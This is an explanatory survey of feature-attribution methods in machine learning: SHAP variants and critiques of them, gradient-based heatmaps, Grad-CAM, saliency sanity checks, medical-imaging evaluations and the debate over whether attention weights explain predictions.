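Most models require a value in every column, so software that calculates a risk "with only the debt known" has to fill in the other columns. *Marginal* SHAP, also called interventional SHAP, fills them with values from background cases, regardless of the known values. *Conditional* SHAP fills them with values that are likely given the known ones. Sarpong and Commey (2026) note in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that the two versions generally agree only if the features are independent.

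*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) illustrates the difference with a model that takes two inputs, x1 and x2, and outputs x1. In the data, x2 always equals x1, and both are 0 half the time and 1 half the time. When both are 1, the output is 1 and the baseline is 0.5, leaving a gap of 0.5 to divide between the inputs.

| | Marginal SHAP | Conditional SHAP |
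|---|---|---|
| Expected output, neither known | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Expected output, x1 known | 1 | 1 |
| Expected output, x2 known | 0.5 | 1 |
| Expected output, both known | 1 | 1 |
| Share of x1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Share of x2 | 0 | 0.25 |

The marginal version gives x2 no credit, because changing it never changes the output, but the conditional version gives it half, because anyone who knows x2 also knows x1 and can predict the output.

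Marginal SHAP shows which inputs the model's calculation responds to, while conditional SHAP shows which facts about a case help to predict the output. *Stable and Faithful Explanations for Knowledge Tracing* (2026), which studies models of students' learning, summarizes the choice as "true to the model" versus "true to the data". An engineer looking for a faulty column needs the marginal version, but an auditor may prefer the conditional one. For example, if a lender's model uses postcodes but not race, marginal SHAP gives race no credit, whereas conditional SHAP can give it some if postcodes are a proxy for race.

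Janzing and colleagues argue that the marginal version is the right one for attribution. They reason that a program's inputs cause its output, regardless of the causal relationships in the outside world, so an investigator should set some inputs by hand and let the others vary as usual. This is a strong argument if the question is about the program, but it doesn't settle whether an auditor should be asking that question.

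The software has added to the confusion. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with conditional expectations, but KernelSHAP approximates them by treating the features as independent, which makes its results marginal. TreeSHAP's original method uses the proportion of training cases in each branch, so it reflects some of the correlations. But as Kumar and colleagues point out, it can't give credit to a column the trees never use, because the trees hold no information about it. According to *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026), recent releases of TreeSHAP use the marginal version by default. Two analysts using the same package on the same model could therefore report different numbers.

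Kumar and colleagues call the choice a "catch-22" because both versions have serious problems. Marginal SHAP runs the model on combinations of feature values that may be impossible, such as an applicant with an annual income of £90,000 and take-home pay of £900 a month. No such applicant appears in the training data, but the model's prediction for one affects a real applicant's explanation. Permutation importance and partial dependence have the same weakness.

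Conditional SHAP avoids impossible applicants, but someone has to estimate how the columns vary together for every group of known features. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* lists software that does this for global importance scores and finds that none of it attaches confidence intervals with established guarantees. The results also depend on how many columns the analyst counts. Kumar and colleagues prove this with a redundant feature, and their formulas can be applied to the example of debt and missed payments. Suppose the table contains a second debt column that exactly copies the first:

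missed payments = ⅓ × 20 + ⅔ × 40 = 33.3 points

each debt column = ⅓ × 10 + ⅙ × 30 = 8.3 points

The score for missed payments rises from 30 points to 33.3, and the total for debt falls from 20 to 16.7, although the second debt column added no information. If the analyst treats the two debt columns as one player, missed payments return to 30 and debt to 20. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) supports this kind of grouping by proving that group scores can represent some very simple functions of correlated features that individual feature scores can't.

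Retraining can also shift weight between correlated columns, such as the two income columns, and so reverse their order in an explanation. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that when features are collinear (one nearly determines another), no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete at once. In simulations with two features of nearly equal effect, the order flipped 48% of the time under one SHAP setting and 34% under another, so changing the setting doesn't remove the problem. A bank could avoid overstating its results by reporting such columns as tied.

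### When methods disagree

Krishna and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies to study how often explanations conflict in practice. Of these, 22 said they almost always used several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had seen the methods disagree. By disagreement they usually meant different top features, a different feature order or opposite signs. All but one thought the raw numbers from different methods were not comparable.

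The researchers then compared six methods: LIME, KernelSHAP and four that use gradients. One test used a neural network that predicted from seven columns whether COMPAS had rated a defendant as high or low risk. For ten of the 15 pairs of methods, the two rankings of the columns were negatively correlated for several defendants. The methods generally disagreed more on a credit dataset with 20 columns.

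One of their measures was the overlap between two methods' most important features:

feature agreement = (number of features in both top-k lists) / k

Agreement on this measure was relatively high for the COMPAS data. But with seven columns and k = 5, any two lists must share at least three features, so the score can't fall below 0.6. Random lists would average about 0.71.

Some of the conflict arises because the methods measure different things. Plain gradients agreed well with SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over slightly altered inputs. Gradients multiplied by the input agreed well with integrated gradients, which adds up gradients along a path from a baseline. The two pairs disagreed strongly with each other, probably because the first measures slopes and the second measures contributions, so both can be right about the same prediction.

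In a separate study, Krishna and colleagues showed 25 academics and industry practitioners pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. Participants chose KernelSHAP in about 67% of the disagreements that involved it, and gradients multiplied by the input in 7%. A third of their reasons concerned a method's theory or publication date, and another third concerned whether the explanation matched their intuition. Relying on intuition is risky because a doctor who did so would have rejected a faithful explanation of the pneumonia model's asthma pattern and missed the fault.

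The paper also reports how people resolve disagreements in their daily work, though only 14 responded. Twelve of them (86%) described arbitrary rules of thumb or no way of resolving disagreements, and the other two used measures of faithfulness.

*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that different explanation methods agree more often. This could keep a bank from giving an applicant two conflicting explanations. But two methods can agree and both be wrong, so agreement alone is not evidence that the explanations are faithful to the model.

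### What the impossibility theorems rule out

A positive attribution for debt may not mean that more debt would raise the risk, though people often read it that way. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022; published in PNAS in 2024) proves that this inference can be no better than guessing.

A SHAP value doesn't show whether a small increase in an input would raise or lower the prediction. Suppose two models predict risk from debt alone. Both give an applicant a risk of 30% and average 10% over all applicants. Because debt is the only input, SHAP attributes the whole difference of 20 percentage points to it in both models. In one model, risk rises with debt at her level. In the other, risk has a local peak just below her level, so slightly more debt would *lower* her risk.

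The theorem extends this to models with many inputs. It covers any method that is *complete*, meaning that the attributions add up to the gap from the baseline, and *linear*, meaning that in an additive model each feature's attribution depends only on its own curve. SHAP and integrated gradients are both complete and linear. Suppose someone uses only the attribution to decide whether a model has a certain behaviour near one case, such as a rising risk. Then:

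sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1

Sensitivity is the chance of detecting the behaviour when it is present, and specificity is the chance of ruling it out when it is absent. Each is taken for the model that makes it lowest. Guessing by coin toss gives 0.5 for both, which reaches the same limit.

The theorem assumes that the models are flexible enough, as neural networks are, to change far from the applicant while staying the same near her, so it does not apply to linear models. It also describes the worst case, and real models might give better results, so the researchers looked at averages too. For a family of simple curves with random coefficients, the sign of the attribution was wrong between 25% and 50% of the time.

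They also ran experiments on five tabular and three image datasets, training ten neural networks on each. To get the correct answers, they moved one feature up and down by 10% of its range and recorded the outputs. They then tested whether the attributions could predict which direction raised the output and whether the feature mattered much. SHAP and integrated gradients did about as well as guessing in almost every test. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, though not reliably. The experiments included no boosted trees, so they don't measure how well SHAP works on the models that banks often use it to explain.

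Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then querying the model directly. In one of their examples, about 20,000 runs are enough to detect whether a model is sensitive to small changes in any of ten features, with no false alarms and a detection rate above 90%. The example assumes a limit on how steeply the model's output can change. A narrower question, such as whether paying off £3,000 would change a loan decision, needs only one more run.

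### Counterexamples to SHAP

Huang and Marques-Silva raise a different objection to SHAP. In *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023), they call a feature *relevant* to a prediction if it belongs to some minimal set of features whose values guarantee that prediction. They show that a relevant feature can get a score of zero while an irrelevant one gets a larger score. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that such reversals occur for yes-or-no functions with any number of variables.

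Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, give an example with two inputs, each 0 or 1:

| x1 | x2 | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 or 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | −0.5 |
| 0 | 1 | 1.5 |

The case to explain has both inputs at 1. Its output is 1, and x1 alone guarantees that. The average over all four combinations is 0.75. With x1 known, the expected output is 1, and with x2 known, it is 1.25. The Shapley values are:

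x1: ½ (1 − 0.75) + ½ (1 − 1.25) = 0

x2: ½ (1.25 − 0.75) + ½ (1 − 1) = 0.25

SHAP assigns all of the credit to x2, even though x2 couldn't have changed the output in this case. Marginal and conditional SHAP give the same result because the four combinations are equally likely, so the inputs are independent.

The arithmetic is correct, so the dispute is about how to interpret the scores. SHAP measures how much learning each feature's value changes the expected output on average, and learning x2 first does raise the expected output. The example shows that a score of zero does not mean a feature played no part, but it is a much weaker objection to using SHAP to explain why an output differs from the average.

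Létoffé and colleagues keep Shapley's rule but change the payoff. They set v(S) to 1 if the features in S guarantee the prediction and 0 if they don't, so x1 gets the full credit. They compared this method's feature rankings with SHAP's on 11 datasets, using a score that runs from 0 for no overlap to 1 for identical top features. The average score was 0.84 on the iris dataset but below 0.1 on another. The researchers conclude that the two methods are essentially uncorrelated, but that claim is too strong for the iris result.

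The comparison can't show that the new scores are better for every purpose, because those scores measure exactly the property that the critics consider important. If the bank would refuse an applicant at any level of debt, her debt gets a score of zero even if it raises her risk from 20% to 60%. For complex models, the software also checks the guarantee against only a sample of cases, so a combination of feature values outside the sample could violate it.

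### Replies and remaining uses

One objection is that the counterexamples are toy models. Huang and Marques-Silva anticipated this objection in *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023), and Létoffé and colleagues have since described continuous models with the same fault. These researchers have not established how often the fault misleads people about the credit or medical models in use.

Defenders of SHAP also appeal to its record. Létoffé and colleagues quote a 2025 reply which says that SHAP has proved effective and contributed to significant discoveries in science, engineering and business. The reply also mentions that the original paper had more than 34,000 citations. Létoffé and colleagues answer that popularity can't establish rigour. The discoveries are some evidence in SHAP's favour, because a scientist can use an attribution to choose a hypothesis and then test it by experiment.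 A refused applicant usually can't test her explanation this way, so SHAP's success in science is poor evidence that the explanation is faithful.

There is also little evidence that SHAP helps people judge individual predictions. Kumar and colleagues cite a survey in which many data scientists misunderstood SHAP's output but still used it to decide whether a model was ready for release. Another study they cite found no evidence that SHAP helped users assess whether predictions were correct. A model's developer can also make its explanations misleading.

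Sarpong and Commey take a middle position, arguing that every attribution method depends on assumptions and that the question of which of two methods is correct usually has no answer until someone chooses which properties matter. They propose a ten-item checklist for reporting those assumptions. For the applicant with a predicted risk of 60%, a bank would have to state that it measured the 20- and 30-point contributions from an average risk of 10%, which people it averaged over, and how it filled in the missing features.

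## Heatmaps for deep networks

A loan applicant can understand that her debt added 20 points to her risk score because she knows what debt is. A pixel has no fixed meaning, so if a network detects pneumonia on a chest X-ray, a doctor learns nothing from a number for the pixel in row 112, column 87.

A single pixel also has very little effect. Its neighbours are usually almost the same shade, so changing one pixel leaves the visible pattern intact, and the attribution for one patch of fluid may be spread over thousands of pixels. Tokens have more meaning than pixels, but often too little to interpret alone. Software may split "cardiomegaly" (an enlarged heart) into several fragments, and the "no" in "no sign of pneumonia" matters only in combination with the words after it.

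Software therefore usually displays the attributions as a heatmap, or saliency map, which colours each pixel or word by its attribution. However, a bright patch over the heart doesn't show whether the network responded to the heart's size, its outline or a pacemaker wire lying across it.

### The plain gradient

The simplest heatmap shows the gradient of the score for one class:

E(x) = ∂S/∂x

Here x is the list of pixel values and S is the network's score for, say, pneumonia, before the software converts it to a probability. A pixel is bright if the score is sensitive to small changes in its value.

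The gradient measures the slope at the actual image, so it can miss evidence that has already had its full effect. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, illustrate this with a network that has a single input:

F(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x)

| Input x | Output F(x) | Gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 1.5 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 |

Raising the input from 0 to 2 raises the output by 1, but the curve is flat at 2, so the gradient there is 0. This is called saturation. A beak might raise a bird classifier's score so much that a slightly sharper beak would add nothing. A gradient heatmap would then leave the beak dark.

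### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan and colleagues proposed adding up the gradients on the way from a baseline image to the actual one. If the baseline x′ is a black image, the software gradually brightens it into the X-ray and calculates the gradient at each stage. The attribution for pixel i is:

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

The number α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the actual image. In the example above, with a baseline of 0 and an input of 2, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second half:

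IG = (2 − 0) × ½ = 1

The attributions from integrated gradients add up to the difference between the model's output for the actual image and its output for a baseline image. In practice, the software approximates the integral by averaging gradients at 20 to 300 points between the two images, so one heatmap takes 20 to 300 gradient calculations.

The straight path is a choice, and it can assign credit differently from Shapley values. Suppose the output is the smaller of two inputs, one rising from 0 to 1 and the other from 0 to 3. Integrated gradients gives all the credit to the first input because it is smaller all along the path, whereas Shapley values split the credit equally. Sundararajan and colleagues say that preferring either answer is somewhat subjective. They also argued that their method was the only one of its kind to satisfy certain axioms. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of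 the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) reports that other researchers found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims, and it proves uniqueness under four other sets of axioms.

### How the baseline changes the heatmap

*Guidelines For The Choice Of The Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods* (2025) separates the formula into two factors, the distance from the baseline and the accumulated gradients. If a pixel has the same value as the baseline, the distance is zero, so the pixel gets zero attribution regardless of how the network uses it.

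This can hide the most important part of a medical image. In a photograph of a dark mole on lighter skin, with brightness running from 0 for black to 1 for white, a mole pixel might have a brightness of 0.1 and a skin pixel 0.7.

| Baseline | Distance for the mole pixel | Distance for the skin pixel |
|---|---|---|
| Black (0) | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| White (1) | −0.9 | −0.3 |

If the accumulated gradients were equal, a black baseline would give the skin seven times as much credit as the mole, and a white one would give the mole three times as much as the skin. The real gradients would also differ, because the two paths pass through different images. *Improving Interpretability in Medical Imaging Diagnosis using Adversarial Training* (2020) rejects the black baseline for skin cancer for this reason and uses random noise instead. A black baseline could cause the same problem for a collapsed lung, since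 the escaped air looks dark on an X-ray.

Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline that the network scores near zero, but several images may meet that condition. *Best of both worlds* (2021) lists six options, including the average of all the images and an image chosen to make the network as uncertain as possible. If the baseline is a single shade, the heatmap gives no credit to pixels of that shade. *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors* (2019) avoids this with *expected gradients*, which uses many images from a dataset as baselines and averages the results. The values in each of these heatmaps correctly add up to the difference between the image's score and the baseline score, so checking the sum can't show which baseline to use. A hospital that displays such a heatmap should state the baseline next to it.

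### Grad-CAM

Grad-CAM, introduced by Selvaraju and colleagues in *Grad-CAM* (2016), highlights regions of an image rather than single pixels. It works on convolutional networks, which slide small filters across an image. Each filter produces a feature map, a coarse grid of numbers showing where a particular pattern occurs. One filter might respond to beaks and another to patches of sky, although nobody assigns them these roles.

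The method takes the feature maps from the last convolutional layer, Aᵏ, and calculates how strongly each one affects the class score on average:

αₖ = (1/Z) Σ ∂S/∂Aᵏᵢⱼ

The sum runs over all Z cells of the grid. The software then adds the feature maps together with these weights and sets negative totals to zero:

heatmap at cell (i, j) = max(0, Σ αₖ Aᵏᵢⱼ)

Suppose the beak filter has a weight of 0.5 and the sky filter −0.2. A cell where they output 4 and 5 gets 0.5 × 4 − 0.2 × 5 = 1. A cell where they output 0 and 5 gets −1, so it stays dark. Finally, the software enlarges the grid to the size of the image.

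The heatmap depends on the class, so a photograph of a dog and a cat can produce one map for "dog" and another for "cat". In the original user studies, Grad-CAM helped untrained people tell a stronger network from a weaker one.

A Grad-CAM map may be closely tied to the score without being useful evidence that the score is right. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, point out that in many networks the map is just the class score rearranged. These networks average each feature map and take a weighted sum of the averages:

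S = b + Σ wₖ × mean(Aᵏ) = b + mean over cells of (Σ wₖ Aᵏᵢⱼ)

Here b is a constant. The expression in brackets is the Grad-CAM map, apart from its scale and the removal of negative values. A doctor who sees a high score and a bright heatmap therefore sees the same information twice.

### Randomizing the network

A heatmap that looks plausible may reflect the photograph more than the network. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues tested this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). They replaced the weights of a network trained to recognize objects in photographs with random numbers in 17 stages, starting at the output end. At each stage, they compared the new heatmaps with the originals to see whether they changed as the network lost what it had learned.

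| Method | Effect of randomizing the weights |
|---|---|
| Gradient | The map changed |
| Grad-CAM | The map changed |
| Integrated gradients | The bird's outline stayed visible, but the signs of the attributions were scrambled |
| Guided backpropagation | The map hardly changed |

Guided backpropagation computes a version of the gradient, discarding negative values on the way back through the network. It produces sharp, attractive pictures. In this test, they looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that outlines objects without a trained model.

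In a second test, the researchers shuffled the training labels and trained networks to memorize them. The networks reached more than 95% accuracy on the training images but did no better than chance on new ones. Guided backpropagation and integrated gradients both still marked most of a handwritten zero, though the signs changed for integrated gradients. The formula for integrated gradients helps explain its result. With a black baseline, it gives a black background zero credit for any network, so the digit's shape still shows even if the gradients are random.

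Adebayo and colleagues concluded that methods that fail these tests are unsuitable for debugging a model. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) likewise found that the methods leaving the gradients unmodified were sensitive to randomized weights. But critics have since challenged the tests' conclusions on two grounds.

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, object to the choice of images. A picture of a handwritten digit contains nothing except the digit, so even an untrained network might give a heatmap that highlights it. The heatmaps from the trained and untrained networks would then match even if the method had no fault. Yona and Greenfeld built tasks in which the right answer depended on only part of the picture. In one, they placed an object from one group, such as an espresso, next to an object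 from another, such as a baboon, and trained a network to name the first. Guided backpropagation highlighted both objects for an untrained network but only the espresso for the trained one. Guided backpropagation and the plain gradient both passed the redesigned test, so it gave no reason to prefer either.

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, object to the scoring. One common measure of similarity between two maps, SSIM, contains this factor:

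(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C)

Here σ_A² and σ_B² are the variances of the two maps, σ_AB is their covariance and C is a small constant. If both maps are random noise, the covariance is about zero and so is the factor. The maps therefore get an excellent score for changing, even though they explain nothing. This favours the plain gradient, which is noisy in deep networks.

Binder and colleagues also argue that a faithful heatmap should stay partly the same when only the top layers are randomized. If the lower layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, the layers above them can't either. This argument weakens as the randomization reaches the lower layers, and the original study found that guided backpropagation heatmaps stayed the same even then. However, guided backpropagation did better than the gradient and integrated gradients when Binder and colleagues blurred parts of an image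 and checked whether the heatmap had predicted the effect on the output.

The blurring test also has weaknesses. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a study of breast MRI, notes that the results depend on the size of the altered regions, what replaces them, and whether the investigator tracks the predicted class or the correct one. A network may also react to a grey square simply because it has never encountered one.

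Researchers still use the randomization test. *Playing the network backward* (2026) applies it to new methods but leaves out SSIM because of Binder and colleagues' findings. The test is best used as a reason to investigate a method further. Sarpong and Commey regard passing as necessary but not sufficient, and Yona and Greenfeld's results show that a failure may come from the choice of task.

### Heatmaps and radiologists

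In medicine, researchers can compare a heatmap with the area where an expert finds disease. Saporta, Gui and colleagues (2021) did this in *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* for seven heatmap methods and ten findings, such as fluid around the lung. Two radiologists outlined each finding as the reference. A separate group of radiologists also located the findings, so the comparison allowed for disagreement between experts.

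The researchers used two measures:

overlap = (area in both outlines) / (area in either outline)

hit rate = (cases in which the brightest point falls inside the reference outline) / (all cases)

Grad-CAM generally did best of the seven methods. In the 2022 version of the preprint, its overlap was 26.6% worse than the radiologists' on average, and its hit rate was 29.4% worse. The gap in overlap was largest for lung lesions, at 76.2%, but on two findings Grad-CAM had better overlap than the radiologists. Heatmaps did worst on small findings and complicated shapes, probably in part because Grad-CAM's grid had only 14 by 14 cells. On a typical X-ray of 2,000 by 2,000 pixels, each cell covers about 20,000 pixels.

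Accurate predictions didn't guarantee accurate heatmaps. The network detected support devices, such as tubes and pacemakers, with an AUC of 0.969, but the heatmap's brightest point fell on the device only 36% of the time.

Saporta and colleagues admit that they can't tell whether the networks or the heatmaps were at fault. A network might detect a collapsed lung from the drain that doctors insert to treat it. A heatmap that highlighted the drain would then score badly for missing the disease, even though it faithfully showed a serious fault in the network. If the network used the lung and the heatmap wrongly highlighted the drain, the score would be just as bad. The study shows that doctors shouldn't use these heatmaps to locate disease, but it is weaker evidence about whether the heatmaps are faithful.

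### Newer tests on X-rays

Chapagai and colleagues tested something more useful to a hospital in operation, namely whether a heatmap can warn that a particular prediction is wrong. They trained two networks on X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and tested them there, at Stanford and at two hospitals in Hanoi. One was a convolutional network and the other a transformer, a design that was already standard for language models before researchers applied it to images. For each finding the networks reported, the researchers measured how far the heatmap concentrated on the chest:

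enrichment = (share of attribution inside the chest) / (share of the image that the chest covers)

If heatmaps reveal errors, correct predictions should have higher enrichment than false alarms. For the convolutional network, the table gives the chance that a correct prediction scores higher than a false alarm, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. The network's confidence is the distance between its score and the threshold for reporting a finding.

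| Site | Grad-CAM enrichment | Network's confidence |
|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.484 | 0.646 |
| Stanford | 0.487 | 0.607 |
| Hanoi | 0.618 | 0.685 |

Adding enrichment to an error detector based on confidence improved it by at most 0.011 at any site, even allowing for sampling error. In Hanoi it made the detector worse for the convolutional network. At a given level of confidence, predictions with more concentrated heatmaps were slightly more likely to be wrong at NIH but less likely to be wrong in Hanoi, so a hospital there that adopted the NIH rule would have put more trust in predictions that were more likely to be wrong.

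Both networks' Grad-CAM maps had passed the randomization test, which shows why passing it isn't enough. However, enrichment is a crude measure. More than 97% of the convolutional network's reported findings had maps concentrated on the chest to some degree, so enrichment can't identify a map that highlights the wrong part of a lung, an error a radiologist might notice.

Medical imaging has also begun to use vision-language models, which answer written questions about an image. In *Attention Without Grounding*, Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026) covered each of 256 patches of an X-ray in turn and recorded how much the answer's score changed. They compared these changes with six kinds of heatmap. For three versions of the medical model MedGemma, integrated gradients had correlations of −0.21 to −0.28 with the measured changes, so the patches it marked as important tended to matter less than the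 others.

One of the models, LLaVA-RAD, gave the same answer with and without the X-ray 99.1% of the time. Software can still draw a heatmap for such an answer, and a doctor might take the heatmap as proof that the model had used the image.

Sadanandan and Behzadan report that two ordinary X-ray classifiers did better on their tests, but the figures are mixed. Grad-CAM's brightest point fell inside the radiologists' outline in 37.5% of cases with one classifier, compared with 44% to 51% for the best MedGemma method, which combines gradients with attention weights. The covered-patch test is stronger evidence against the vision-language heatmaps, because it doesn't assume the model should use the same region as a radiologist.

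### Do heatmaps protect clinicians from a biased model?

Even an inaccurate heatmap might help if it alerted a doctor to an obvious fault. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues tested this in a randomized study published in *JAMA* in 2023. They recruited 457 hospital clinicians in 13 US states and showed them descriptions of real patients with respiratory failure, including chest X-rays. The clinicians judged whether each patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. All of them saw AI predictions for some patients, and 226 also saw heatmaps.

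Some predictions came from deliberately biased models. In *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, Malcom and Smith describe one such model, which predicted a high likelihood of pneumonia for anyone aged 80 or over. Its heatmaps highlighted irrelevant features such as low bone density, a sign of age.

The medical news outlet The Hospitalist reports these changes from the clinicians' unaided accuracy of 73%, in percentage points:

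| | Without heatmaps | With heatmaps |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The heatmaps recovered only about two of the eleven points lost to the biased model. Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the team had made the faults obvious, with maps that highlighted only irrelevant parts of the X-ray, and had expected the clinicians to notice. A clinician who noticed the highlighted bones would still have had to work out that the model was responding to age.

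The study used an online survey, and its participants were younger than average, so clinicians treating real patients might behave differently. But another experiment also found little benefit. The systematic review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. AI predictions raised their accuracy from 82.5% to 87.7%. Adding heatmaps raised it to 88.5%, a further gain that was not statistically significant.

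A hospital would do better to look for such biases before release by comparing a model's accuracy across age groups and testing it on patients from other hospitals. A developer who suspects that a model relies on bone density can use a heatmap to decide where to start, but then needs to alter the bones in the image and run the model again.

### Concepts and prototypes

Two other kinds of method use concepts people can already name, such as stripes or a beak, instead of leaving the viewer to interpret a bright patch.

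A *concept activation vector* represents a concept as a direction in a network's internal activations, the numbers that one of its layers produces. To test whether a zebra classifier uses stripes, an investigator collects pictures with stripes and pictures without them, records the activations for both sets, and fits a linear boundary between them. The vector v points across the boundary towards the striped pictures. The effect of moving a zebra picture's activations a slightly in that direction is:

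sensitivity = ∇S(a) · v

Here ∇S(a) is the gradient of the zebra score with respect to the activations. If the sensitivity is positive for 80 of 100 zebra pictures, the concept's score is 0.8. This score describes how the classifier treats zebras in general, which a heatmap for one picture can't do. But it still has the saturation problem. *Best of both worlds* combines concepts with integrated gradients, which again requires choosing a baseline.

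The main danger is that the vector may not represent the named concept. If most of the striped pictures also contain grass, the vector will partly stand for grass. In a layer with thousands of activations, a linear boundary can also separate almost any two small sets of pictures, even random ones, so finding a boundary doesn't prove that the network has learned the concept. Investigators therefore need to repeat the test with random sets and check that the real concept gives clearly different scores.

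A *prototype network* builds the comparison into the model. During training it stores patches from training pictures, such as the head of one sparrow and the wing of another. It classifies a new picture by measuring how closely parts of it match these prototypes and adding up the results:

class score = Σ wₖ × similarity(picture, prototype k)

A birdwatcher can see which patches matched and how much each added to the score. This sum is part of the model's own calculation, unlike a heatmap from a separate method.

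But the network measures similarity between internal activations, and two patches can have similar activations without looking alike to a person. The display might pair two birds' heads when the match depends on background colour or compression artifacts, and a birdwatcher would probably assume that the beaks matched. The last step is as readable as a linear credit score, but its inputs are similarities computed by a deep network that nobody can follow.

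## Attention maps and what they show

A transformer calculates *attention weights*, which control how information moves between parts of the input. An attention map is a picture of these weights. It seems to explain the model without a separate method, but the weights are only one part of the model's calculation.

### How attention works

A transformer represents each token as a vector, a list of numbers that changes from layer to layer. Each layer has several attention heads, which pass information between tokens. A head multiplies every token's vector by three learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value. The queries and keys determine how much of one token's value another token receives.

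To find the weight that token i gives to token j, the head multiplies the query of i by the key of j, entry by entry, and adds up the products. It divides the total by √d, where d is the number of entries in a key, and applies a function called softmax, which makes the weights positive and makes them add up to 1:

αᵢⱼ = exp(qᵢ · kⱼ / √d) / Σₘ exp(qᵢ · kₘ / √d)

outputᵢ = Σⱼ αᵢⱼ vⱼ

Suppose a head is processing the word "it" in an insurance document, and only three earlier words are available. If their scores are 2 for "policy", 1 for "pipes" and 0 for "covers", the softmax turns them into weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The layer combines the outputs of all its heads, adds the result to the old vector for "it", and passes the sum through a feed-forward network. The next layer repeats the process with its own matrices.

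The 0.67 is a mixing proportion inside one head, not the share of the model's answer that "policy" accounts for. In a late layer, it may not even be specific to that word, because the vector at that position already contains information from other words.

### Weight and contribution

An attention head multiplies each token's value vector by the token's attention weight, so the token's contribution to the output depends on the vector's length as well as the weight. A token with a weight of 0.9 and a value vector of length 0.1 adds a vector of length 0.09 to the output. A token with a weight of 0.1 and a value vector of length 5 adds a vector of length 0.5, more than five times as long, but an attention map would show the first token as nine times brighter.

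In *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020) found that this happens in practice. They ran 992 passages from Wikipedia through BERT, an early transformer with 12 layers of 12 heads, and measured the length of each weighted vector. BERT puts a separator marker after each passage. Earlier researchers had noticed that these markers got very large weights, but that changing those weights hardly affected the model's predictions. This is because the separators' vectors were short, and tended to be shortest where the weights were largest (a rank correlation of −0.69), so the markers contributed little. Common words also had shorter vectors than rare ones, a difference that the weights didn't show.

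A vector's length is a better guide to its influence on the answer than its attention weight, but it still doesn't measure that influence. Two long vectors that point in opposite directions can cancel out, and later layers may not use what remains.

### The dispute over attention as explanation

The best-known debate about attention maps began in 2019 and concerned an older type of neural network. In these networks, a recurrent encoder reads the text word by word in both directions and produces a vector for each word. A single attention layer then combines the vectors, and the network uses the result to classify the text.

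Jain and Wallace (2019) reasoned in *Attention is not Explanation* that if attention weights explain a prediction, they should agree with other measures of importance, and very different weights should produce a different prediction. They first ranked the words in each text by attention and compared this with rankings by gradient and by the effect of deleting each word. On a scale where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation, the agreement between attention and gradients was about 0.37 for film reviews and about 0.1 for posts about hockey or baseball. In a simpler network, whose encoder processed each word separately, it was around 0.65 on both tasks.

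They then changed the attention weights and left the rest of the trained network alone. For one negative film review, the original map highlighted the word "waste". A computer search found weights that highlighted "was" instead and gave practically the same prediction. Shuffling the weights at random changed the output by a median of only 0.006. The main exception was detecting diabetes from hospital notes. When the network predicted diabetes, changing the weights did change the output, probably because a few words were decisive.

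These results show that a bright "waste" on the map is poor evidence that the word caused the verdict. They don't show that the network could have produced the alternative weights by itself. Jain and Wallace acknowledge that its attention layer might assign those weights a low probability. They also warn against treating gradients or word deletion as the correct measure of a word's importance.

*Is Attention Interpretable?* (Serrano and Smith, 2019) used an easier test. It examined only whether the weights correctly ranked the vectors entering the attention layer by importance, regardless of how those vectors related to the original words. Serrano and Smith set selected weights to zero, rescaled the rest and checked whether the classification changed. In networks that applied attention to whole sentences, removing the sentence with the highest weight usually had more effect than removing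 a random one, but in 84% to 90% of cases neither removal changed the decision.

Serrano and Smith also removed items in order of attention until the decision changed, then did the same in order of gradient. For 10 of the 16 networks with encoders, the gradient order needed fewer removals on more than half of the test texts. In networks without an encoder, attention did about as well as gradients, or better. The study supports treating a high weight as a rough hint, but it doesn't support treating the top few weights as a list of reasons for the decision.

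Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) objected in *Attention is not not Explanation* that Jain and Wallace had chosen new attention weights separately for each text, as if the weights were independent of the network that calculates them. An average film review in the data had 179 tokens, so a search could adjust 179 attention weights to reproduce one prediction. They also argued that a second possible explanation doesn't make the first one false.

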